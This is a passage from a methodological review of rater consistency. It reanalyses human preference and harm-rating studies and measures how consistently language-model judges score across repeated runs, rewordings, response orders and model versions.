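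That may be right, but the data also fit another explanation. Three people working separately will rarely label the same tweet within the same minute, let alone 901 tweets. The students must often have been going through the tweets at the same time, perhaps in the same room. The researchers describe them as working independently, and the software hid their labels from each other, but even a few remarks about hard cases would have raised their agreement. If they made such remarks, the 0.92 is inflated and the 0.60 is closer to how well they agree when each works alone. The time between labels also grew from batch to batch, so its effect can't be separated from that of other changes during the project.

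A repeat round could help show which explanation is right. The students would relabel a sample of early and late tweets, alone and rested. If tiredness caused the decline, they should contradict many of their own late labels and agree with each other more than before. If they see the late tweets differently from each other, they should repeat their labels and still disagree. If they had helped each other at the start, their agreement on the early tweets should fall. The project ran for about ten weeks, so the organisers could have mixed 50 tweets from the first batch into the last one, at least a month later, without recalling anybody.

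The defence also fails when only one annotator labels each item, because there is no vote to remove that person's slips. Artstein's procedure leads to single annotation after the agreement test, and the audit by Mei and colleagues is an example. After three weeks of training, three contributors coded five papers. On yes-or-no questions, their answers matched the ones the two lead researchers had agreed on 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The three contributors and two leads then each coded between 50 and 138 papers alone, and one of the leads checked 105 of the other annotators' papers.

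Slips in such data do not always cancel out. If the annotators wrongly answered "no" for 5% of the papers that had a feature and "yes" for 5% of those that did not, the finding that 46% of papers report agreement would hardly change, since the true figure would be 45.6%. But the audit also found that 11% of papers mention an ethics review, and there the true figure would be 6.7%. When a feature is rare, annotators have many more chances to mark it by mistake than to miss it. Repeating some early papers at the end would show how the error rate changes as one person works through a hundred papers, which an agreement test at the start cannot do.

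The last failure concerns models that learn to predict how each annotator would label a text, like the essay-scoring programs that Gaudeau proposes. The annotator's consistency limits how accurate such a model can appear. Someone who repeats 75% of their labels departs from their settled view about 15% of the time, so a model that had learned their settled views perfectly would match only about 85% of their recorded labels. For someone who repeats 95%, the limit is about 97%. So 80% accuracy would be close to the best possible for the first person but well short of it for the second.

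## Repeat ratings in the human evaluation of language models

Developers use people's ratings both to train language models and to compare them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, annotators choose the better of two responses to a prompt or score a single response. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted ratings. To compare finished models, they collect the same kind of ratings and count how often people prefer each model's responses. Annotators normally rate each output once. A reward model usually learns more from a rating of a new response than from the same person's second rating of an old one, and organisers expect individual mistakes to average out over thousands of ratings.

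Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether the ratings reflect preferences at all. Their concern comes from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. This suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. An annotator who has to score a chatbot's reply from 1 to 100 may also have no opinion and give a score anyway.

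### Similar pairs in two existing datasets

Widely used preference datasets contain too few repeats to test this, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two others for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people talk to language models and rate the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a program to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical, and kept pairs rated by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which is about one standard deviation of the typical annotator's changes in rating.

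By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these 44 by likely cause.

| Suggested cause | Cases | Example | One annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
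| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Error in doing the task | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A response agreeing that an insurrection leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

The greeting is memorable because it is hard to imagine a preference that would put the same polite reply at both ends of the scale. But it appears to account for three of the 44 cases, since its three scores make three pairs, and one of those pairs has the largest difference in the set.

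The causes are the researchers' interpretations. They assigned a case to the first row mainly when they could not think of a reasonable preference about the content, which was usually a greeting, a thank-you or a simple fact. All 18 cases with generic content are in that row. This pattern follows largely from their definitions, though they take it as support for the categories. They acknowledge that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one could give identical scores.

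### Why the two rates are not rates of self-disagreement

Neither the 19.9% nor the 35.7% measures the share of ratings that people fail to repeat. In PRISM, 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs differed in the response or the prompt, and someone who scores a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same question 40 is rating as the task requires. The 44 exact repeats are evidence of inconsistency, but the researchers selected them because their scores differed. They do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so nobody can calculate the share that changed. They also do not report the time between the ratings, and an identical exchange may have come at different points in two different conversations.

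A check on the PRISM figure adds to the doubt. When Ghafouri and colleagues varied the similarity cutoff, they used a much larger pool without explaining why. It had 43,933 pairs at the same cutoff of 0.9, and 54.9% of those were inconsistent. About 26,600 of the pairs at the strictest cutoff have identical prompts, or roughly 19 for each of the pool's 1,396 people. Few people type the same message that often, so most of these pairs are probably several models' answers to one message.

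Other figures reported with the 19.9% seem to come from the larger pool. The average difference across all PRISM pairs was 23.7 points. If only 136 of 683 pairs differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have to differ by almost 59 points on average, but the 44 exact repeats among them differed by an average of 35. The finding that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs may also come from the larger pool.

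PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for the two prompts in four of those pairs. In a pair about animal cruelty, for example, one prompt asks for more graphic detail than the other. These four prompt pairs account for more than half of the 240 inconsistent cases.

The other three are closer to a repeat round, because each makes the same request in different words. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. That last share ranged from 5.0% for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied to 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one annotator scored 100 and 0.

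The average harm score was 79.6 for one reactor request and 64.7 for the other. Occasion noise alone would hardly move the group's average by 15 points, so many annotators must have reacted to the wording in the same way. Alarming phrases may have misled them, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they may have seen a real difference in danger between the two requests. Showing the same people an identical prompt twice would separate their reaction to the wording from their inconsistency.

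### What removing inconsistent annotators did

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis the researchers defined inconsistency in another way, which involved no repeated or similar prompts. They grouped prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme:

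inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance of the same number of their scores drawn at random

A low ratio means that the annotator gives a theme's prompts similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, but prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose the variance of random sets of scores averages 1,000 for each of two annotators. Annotator A gives five prompts about privacy 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, a variance of 10, so A's ratio is 0.01. Annotator B sees clear differences in severity and gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, a variance of 800, so B's ratio is 0.80. B counts as far less consistent, even if B would repeat every score exactly in a second round and A would not.

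The researchers' own statistical model fits this reading. The theme accounted for a variance of 0.036 in the ratio and the annotator for only 0.008, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts. Annotators' age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost nothing.

Annotators with ratios below the median scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, although the abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

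The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the half with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the half with high ratios changed it on 11. Any division of annotators into a harsher and a more lenient half would change verdicts on prompts near the middle of the scale, so the reversals reflect severity at least as much as noise. They are good evidence that the choice of annotators matters to a safety dataset, but showing that the "consistent" half gives more reliable verdicts would require a repeat round.

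### Cost, inattention and noise models

The most practical objection Ghafouri and colleagues address is cost. They accept that full testing is expensive, but recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a later session and otherwise after at least 20 other items. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. If five annotators share the work, each repeats 100 items, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points at 75% agreement. Their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is less useful because it increases the margin to around 20 points.

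Another objection is that inconsistent annotators are not paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. This reply is weakest for the greetings, where a bored annotator who moves the slider anywhere would produce the same scores as one who has no opinion. The remedy is much the same for both annotators, since neither one's ratings contain information about what the person values.

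The strongest objection comes from researchers who model noise. The Bradley–Terry model, which many reward models use, already treats each choice as partly random:

probability of choosing response A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The closer the scores of the two responses, the closer the probability is to 50%. Giving the model an extra setting for each annotator could also account for people who choose more erratically than others. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that an annotator who would pick A three times out of four has a weak preference worth training on. But they argue that a noise model can't distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference, or whose choice depends on irrelevant wording, and that these ratings need different treatment. Developers should discard a rating that reflects no preference, but improve the question if its wording determines the answer.

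They also argue that inconsistency is biased towards lenient harm scores, which ordinary noise models handle badly. That argument relies on the ratio of variances, which is only weak evidence against noise models. The distinction between causes is a better argument, but one set of ratings per person can't establish it either.

### Two planned repeats

Two studies from late 2026 planned for repeat ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history, and a model answered each question once with their personal details and once without. Participants then rated each pair of answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without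 seeing their earlier choices.

The other study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked annotators how alike two responses were. As an earlier section described, it had too few repeats for a precise estimate, but its design helps explain why its annotators look so much more consistent.

| | Memory study | Similarity study |
|---|---|---|
| People who repeated ratings | 10 | 8 |
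| Question | Which response would you prefer to receive? | How similar are the two responses? |
| Interval | 3 days | At least 12 items, in the same round |
| Repeats | 75 | 24 on each of three scales |
| Strict measure | 68.0% preferred the same response again | 67–79% gave the identical score |
| Lenient measure | Not reported | 100% within one point |

The gap between 68% and 100% comes partly from how the two studies counted agreement. Every repeated similarity score was within one point of the original, but two different annotators also scored the same pair within one point of each other 78–84% of the time. A five-point scale doesn't leave much room for larger differences. The two studies have similar rates when only identical answers count, though choosing the same side twice is easier than giving the same score twice on a five-point scale.

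The interval also favoured the similarity study. Its annotators spent about an hour on two rounds of 41 or 42 items each, so 12 items took them around nine minutes. They may have remembered some of their answers, although the researchers reversed the order of the responses. The question was probably also easier to answer consistently, because similarity is largely visible in the text, while a preference depends on what the person wants at that moment.

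In the memory study, participants preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. Part of this difference comes from the scale. Someone who moves one step from "A slightly better" to "about the same" has stopped preferring A, while someone who starts from "A much better" has to move two steps. The study doesn't report how many of the 12 changed "slightly" choices became ties and how many switched sides, and a tie after a slight preference barely contradicts it. The difference of 15 points also has a margin of error of about 22 points, even without accounting for all the repeats coming from only ten people.

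The researchers nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" pairs and evaluated their reward model on the "much better" ones. That left 291 of the 673 pairs in which participants had expressed a preference. Dropping the others made the test labels more dependable but removed the closest cases, which are the hardest to predict. The result therefore shows how well the model predicts strong preferences.

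The model predicted 72.8% of those choices, close to the 73.9% that people repeated. It may still have had room to improve, because the limit on its accuracy is higher than the repeat rate, as with models that imitate individual annotators. If none of the changes were ties, the limit is about 85%, 12 points above the model's accuracy. With only 46 repeats, though, the limit could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. Repeating a few hundred pairs would have shown whether to work on the model or on the labels.

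### One psychiatrist per transcript

Some evaluations give no information about agreement between annotators because each item has a single rater. For example, in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, from Google DeepMind and its partners, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained to interview psychiatric patients with the same model without that training. Psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios, once with each model. A separate panel of 15 psychiatrists then scored the 120 transcripts, with one psychiatrist scoring each transcript once. The trained model's transcript got the higher total score in 46 of the 60 scenarios (76.7%).

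One evaluation can't show how often AI laboratories collect repeat ratings, and a laboratory may run such checks without publishing them. University researchers ran both of the planned repeats described above.

Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate agreement between psychiatrists on the transcripts. They did measure agreement before the experiment, when three psychiatrists reviewed each scenario, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.93. But those psychiatrists were checking whether the scenarios were realistic and correctly specified, and 96.2% of the checks passed. Judging how well a model conducted an interview is a very different task, so the high agreement on scenarios doesn't show that psychiatrists would agree on the transcripts.

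No psychiatrist scored both transcripts from the same scenario, so the difference between the two scores includes the two psychiatrists' severity and settled views as well as their occasion noise. These influences should not systematically favour either model, because the researchers assigned transcripts without regard to the model and the psychiatrists did not know which model had produced each one. Random error would make the models look more alike than they are. On the 18 clinical skills items, the trained model scored 0.73 points higher on a five-point scale, or 0.77 standard deviations of the paired differences. If rater error caused half of the variance in those differences, the effect without it would be 0.77 × √2, or 1.09 standard deviations.

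Without more ratings, we can't tell whether the share is a tenth, a half or three-quarters. Each psychiatrist scored eight transcripts on average. Having each of them score four again several weeks later would add 60 ratings to the original 120 and show how much of the error is occasion noise. Measuring how far psychiatrists differ from each other would require second opinions. If the budget covers only 60 extra ratings, it is probably better to split them into 30 repeats and 30 second opinions.

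Repeat ratings would also help interpret the automatic scorer that the researchers used for larger tests. Its scores correlated with the psychiatrists' at 0.58 for the trained model's transcripts. If a psychiatrist's first and second scores for the same transcripts correlated at only 0.60, the limit that applies to essay-scoring programs would be 0.77 here, and 0.58 would be respectable. If they correlated at 0.90, the limit would be 0.95, and most of the shortfall would be due to the scorer.

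### Rating one's own conversation

Other designs ask raters about their own experience, so a second rater would be answering a different question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire on how reliable a chatbot seems to the person using it. Each of 193 participants talked to two of five chatbots and filled in the questionnaire after each conversation, giving 386 evaluations. Participants wrote their own prompts, including trick questions about people or events that don't exist.

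Müller and colleagues argue that agreement between raters is "not a meaningful property" of such a scale. The questionnaire records how the conversation seemed to the participant, and an observer who reads the transcript can only report their own impression. This argument is fair as long as the scores describe impressions, but it would fail if someone used them to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong, since that has a right answer on which raters ought to agree.

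The researchers report two other checks, both from a single sitting. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether a person's answers to related questions rise and fall together and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87. The questionnaire also pairs opposite statements and assigns a warning value when a participant agrees with both, for example that the response was factually reliable and that the chatbot often made things up. Neither check would detect a participant who gave consistently positive answers one week and consistently negative answers the next.

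A repeat round is the natural test here, but Müller and colleagues leave it to future work. If participants reread their own conversation after two weeks and answered again, any change would come from them. If they instead had a new conversation with the same chatbot, the change would also include differences in their prompts and in the chatbot's answers. Physical therapists face a similar choice between scoring a video of a patient twice and testing the patient again.

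Rereading suits a researcher who wants to know how noisy the questionnaire is, while a new conversation suits a company that plans to survey the same users before and after an update. Scores run from −1 to +1 and are divided into bands 0.5 wide, from very low to high perceived reliability. If the typical error in one person's score over two conversations were 0.15, the smallest detectable change for that person by the physical therapists' formula would be 0.42, nearly a whole band. A user who went from 0.4 to 0.6 would then have moved from "moderate" to "high" without good evidence that their opinion had changed.

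## Language models as raters: agreement across repeated runs

The automatic scorer in the psychiatric study is an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. A researcher can run a repeat round with an LLM judge, as with any other rater, by sending the same model the same prompt and item several times and comparing the answers.

Repeat rounds are easier to run with a model than with a person. Each request normally starts afresh, so the model has no memory of its earlier score and no two-week interval is needed. If a researcher asks again within the same conversation, however, the first score is still in the text that the model reads. Repeats are also cheap. For the essay-marking study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) collected 110,571 responses for about $460, or less than half a cent each. A changed score is also easier to interpret. An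 annotator may have learned something between rounds, but a fixed model does not learn between requests, so the change is noise.

Scores vary between runs mostly because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable option. Suppose a judge gives an essay a score of 8 with 60% probability and 7 with 40%. If it draws from these probabilities, two runs match 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). At a temperature of zero, every run gives 8. The scores then agree perfectly, but they are all wrong if the essay deserves a 5.

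### Three open models in 2025

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models as judges, three times each. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. In another, from the MT-bench benchmark, it read two chatbots' conversations with a user and chose the better one or declared a tie. The accuracy figures below are for the summary task. They average the judge's accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

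| Judge | Alpha across runs, summaries | Alpha across runs, MT-bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached the usual threshold of 0.8 on either task. Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-bench conversations.

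Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, while turning sampling off lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. That loss is tiny, though Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the choice as a trade-off between consistency and performance. The accuracy of ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 2.1 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Qwen3, so a judge without sampling did about as well as a typical single run. The gain from the majority vote is easier to believe, because two correct answers can outvote a wrong one when the runs are sampled separately, but not when all three runs give the same answer.

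These are 2025 results for models that are now well behind the best. The newest of the three was the most consistent, so current models might be more consistent still.

### Newer judges

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, tested four much newer models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each model scored 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one language model played the counsellor and another the client. It scored every session three times, from 1 to 5, on overall quality and on four skills from motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Eight to ten counselling experts, from a panel of 15, scored each session once. The table gives ICCs for single scores.

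| Scale | Same model, repeated runs (range across four models) | Different experts |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with the client | 0.90–0.95 | 0.26 |
| Drawing out the client's reasons to change | 0.85–0.96 | 0.20 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.93 | 0.20 |
| Overall quality | 0.51–0.82 | 0.25 |
| Softening the client's arguments against change | 0.33–0.66 | 0.03 |

The models were far more consistent on the first three scales than the 2025 models were, though the task and coefficient were different. Despite this consistency, all four models rated overall quality between 1.2 and 1.9 points above the experts' average, on a scale that spans only four points. Claude Opus 4.8 rated overall quality the most consistently, at 0.82, but its ratings were still 1.2 points too high. Its ratings for drawing out reasons to change were within 0.1 points of the experts'.

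The lower ICCs in the last two rows don't mean that the scores varied widely between runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an ICC of 0.51 because it hardly distinguished one session from another, which left almost no variance between sessions. It gave one group of six sessions 5 out of 5 for overall quality in all 18 ratings, while the experts gave them 3.25 on average. Its averages for the other two groups were 4.7 and 4.9. The same problem occurs when annotators label every comment "not offensive".

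*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an even wider gap between consistency and accuracy. Two small models that run on an ordinary computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. LLaMA was more consistent but less accurate, overrating answers by 23 points on average, compared with 10 for Qwen.

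Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this, since their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, which is unusually high for free scoring on a 100-point scale. Agreement may have been so high because the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. If most answers were plainly wrong and a few plainly right, people could easily separate them, which would make the model judges' failure to do so look worse.

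The largest of these studies is Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking, which fixed its hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Brazilian student essays, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, three times. Because every model scored every essay repeatedly, the variance splits into the same four parts as in the earlier ICC example:

| Source | Share of variance |
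|---|---|
| Essays, including the questions they answer | 60% |
| Models' severity | 17% |
| Models' settled views of particular essays or questions | 15% |
| Noise between runs | 8% |

The earlier formulas give an ICC of about 0.91 for one model's scores from two runs and 0.60 for scores from two different models. Rerunning a model can reduce only the last 8% of the variance, which is a fifth of the variance that does not come from the essays.

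On average, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human marks and the most severe scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would have missed the gap. The human marks are an uncertain baseline because they came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their markers, but the gap between the models does not depend on them. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the noise, depending on the model, but moved no model's average by more than 9 points. Sunkavalli notes that replication makes a biased estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

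### Comparing a model's consistency with people's

The counselling study's ICCs don't show that models are more reliable than experts, because they measure different kinds of reliability. The models' ICCs of 0.85 or more measure intra-rater reliability, which only noise lowers. The experts' ICC of 0.20 for drawing out reasons to change measures inter-rater reliability, which differences between raters in severity and settled views also lower.

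Suppose a model had the same variances as the human raters in the earlier ICC example. A study that ran the model twice and asked each person once would report an ICC of 0.72 for the model and 0.50 for the people, so the model would wrongly appear to be the better rater.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) evaluates a language model judge that marked passages in AI-generated stories in five African languages and sorted them into categories. Across three runs, the judge's categories matched 87.5% of the time on average, which the researchers describe as "substantially exceeding human agreement". But its F-score for marking exactly the same passages as the human annotators was only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa.

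*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own majority verdict. The paper's table puts this next to agreement of 81% and 66% between people in two other studies. This mixes intra-rater with inter-rater reliability, and it also mixes two different measures. If 80% of a judge's verdicts on a pair go one way and 20% the other, two runs agree only 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). Converted to agreement between two runs, the judges' 86% becomes something between 79% and 86%, which may be no higher than the 81% for people.

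Disagreement between people includes each person's own inconsistency, so a model that agrees with itself less than people agree with one another is almost certainly the less consistent rater. On MT-bench, human raters had an alpha of 0.48 with each other, and Llama 3.1 had 0.27 with itself. When the model's figure is higher, as in the counselling study, the comparison doesn't show which is more consistent.

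A fair comparison also needs repeat ratings from people, on the same items and scale and with the same coefficient. The model should run at the temperature it will have in use, since at temperature zero it would look more consistent than people by default. The counterpart to agreement between people is agreement between different models. The models in Sunkavalli's audit agreed poorly with each other. For four sets of English essays, the standard deviation of the models' average scores was 8 to 15 times what the gap between two trained markers would imply.

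Having the experts score the same sessions again would also help to explain why their agreement with each other was 0.20. If each expert's scores had an ICC of 0.25 with their own scores a few weeks later, the correction for attenuation would put agreement between their underlying views at roughly 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.80. The experts would then largely share a view of good counselling but apply it inconsistently, and averaging more of them would give a trustworthy standard for the models. If the ICC between each expert's two rounds were 0.80, the corrected agreement would be 0.25. The experts would then hold different views, and the models' distance from the panel's average would mean much less. The experts received 500 yen for every three sessions, so repeating all 54 sets would have cost at most 27,000 yen.

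Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend collecting data on people's self-agreement and suggest that it is an upper bound on the self-agreement to expect from a model. Human self-agreement is a useful benchmark, but a model with sampling turned off can easily exceed it.

### Which repeats to run

When a person rates the same items again, the occasion changes, and the researcher tries to keep everything else the same. With a model, the researcher can change one thing at a time.

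| Repeat | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same settings | Noise between runs |
| Reworded prompt | Whether the score depends on phrasing that should not matter |
| Responses in the opposite order | Whether the verdict follows position instead of content |
| New version of the model | Whether severity or settled views have shifted |

Running a judge repeatedly with the same prompt shows how far to trust a small difference. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers ran their judge ten times on 200 items per task. The resulting uncertainty was about as large as the gap between adjacent models in the ranking, so they advise reading the ranking as broad tiers. In Yagubyan's study, the majority verdict from three runs matched the 50-run majority 90% of the time on average, and reaching 95% took eleven runs. The instability was concentrated in about half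 of the tasks, so a researcher can run every item a few times and then add runs where the verdicts differ.

Averaging runs improves the reliability figure regardless of the judge's accuracy. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission design problem five times each. The ICC was 0.75 for a single run and 0.94 for the average of five, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Measured reliability also depends on the coefficient. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored short clinical summaries five times. Every ICC was at least 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, which counts only exact matches as agreement, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00.

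A language model judge can give identical ratings across repeated runs at temperature zero, yet those ratings can still depend on trivial features of the prompt. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges at temperature zero on versions of the same prompt with a few typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They estimated how much items with the same score differed in underlying quality, and set a limit of 10% on how much this estimate could vary across the versions. No judge stayed within the limit on every criterion. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the variation was 3% when it rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers and 100% or more when it rated generated images. In a follow-up test on dialogues, more detailed instructions generally reduced the variation.

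Yagubyan made a bigger change, using a second prompt that also gave step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these reversals may be noise, because when runs split almost evenly, the majority can differ in a new set of 20 runs.

A judge that always chose the first response would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same, but would contradict itself half the time if the order varied at random between runs. The researcher should therefore show each pair equally often in both orders and count the verdicts for each order separately. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o mini favoured the response labelled A in 21 of 29 tasks. Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have favoured its own style instead of the first position, because it had also written all the A responses. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4.1 mini gave mixed verdicts on 7 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan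 attributes this to rounding errors and the way the provider groups requests, although the order of the responses may also have contributed.

Human annotators need this test too, and those in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* took it. They also rated some pairs of identical responses, where any preference comes from something other than content.

A new version of a model is more like a new rater than the same rater on another day. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in every pair, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000, though not always in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see scores drop even if its students wrote just as well.

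Researchers can address this by keeping a fixed set of essays and scoring them with both versions. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would reveal four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100. If people have marked 100 of the essays, the researcher can adjust each version's scores to the human marks, which on average removes the false decline. The old version has to score the set before the switch, because it may be unavailable afterwards. Partway through the audit, the provider cut off the study's access to Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored the Brazilian essays but not the English ones.
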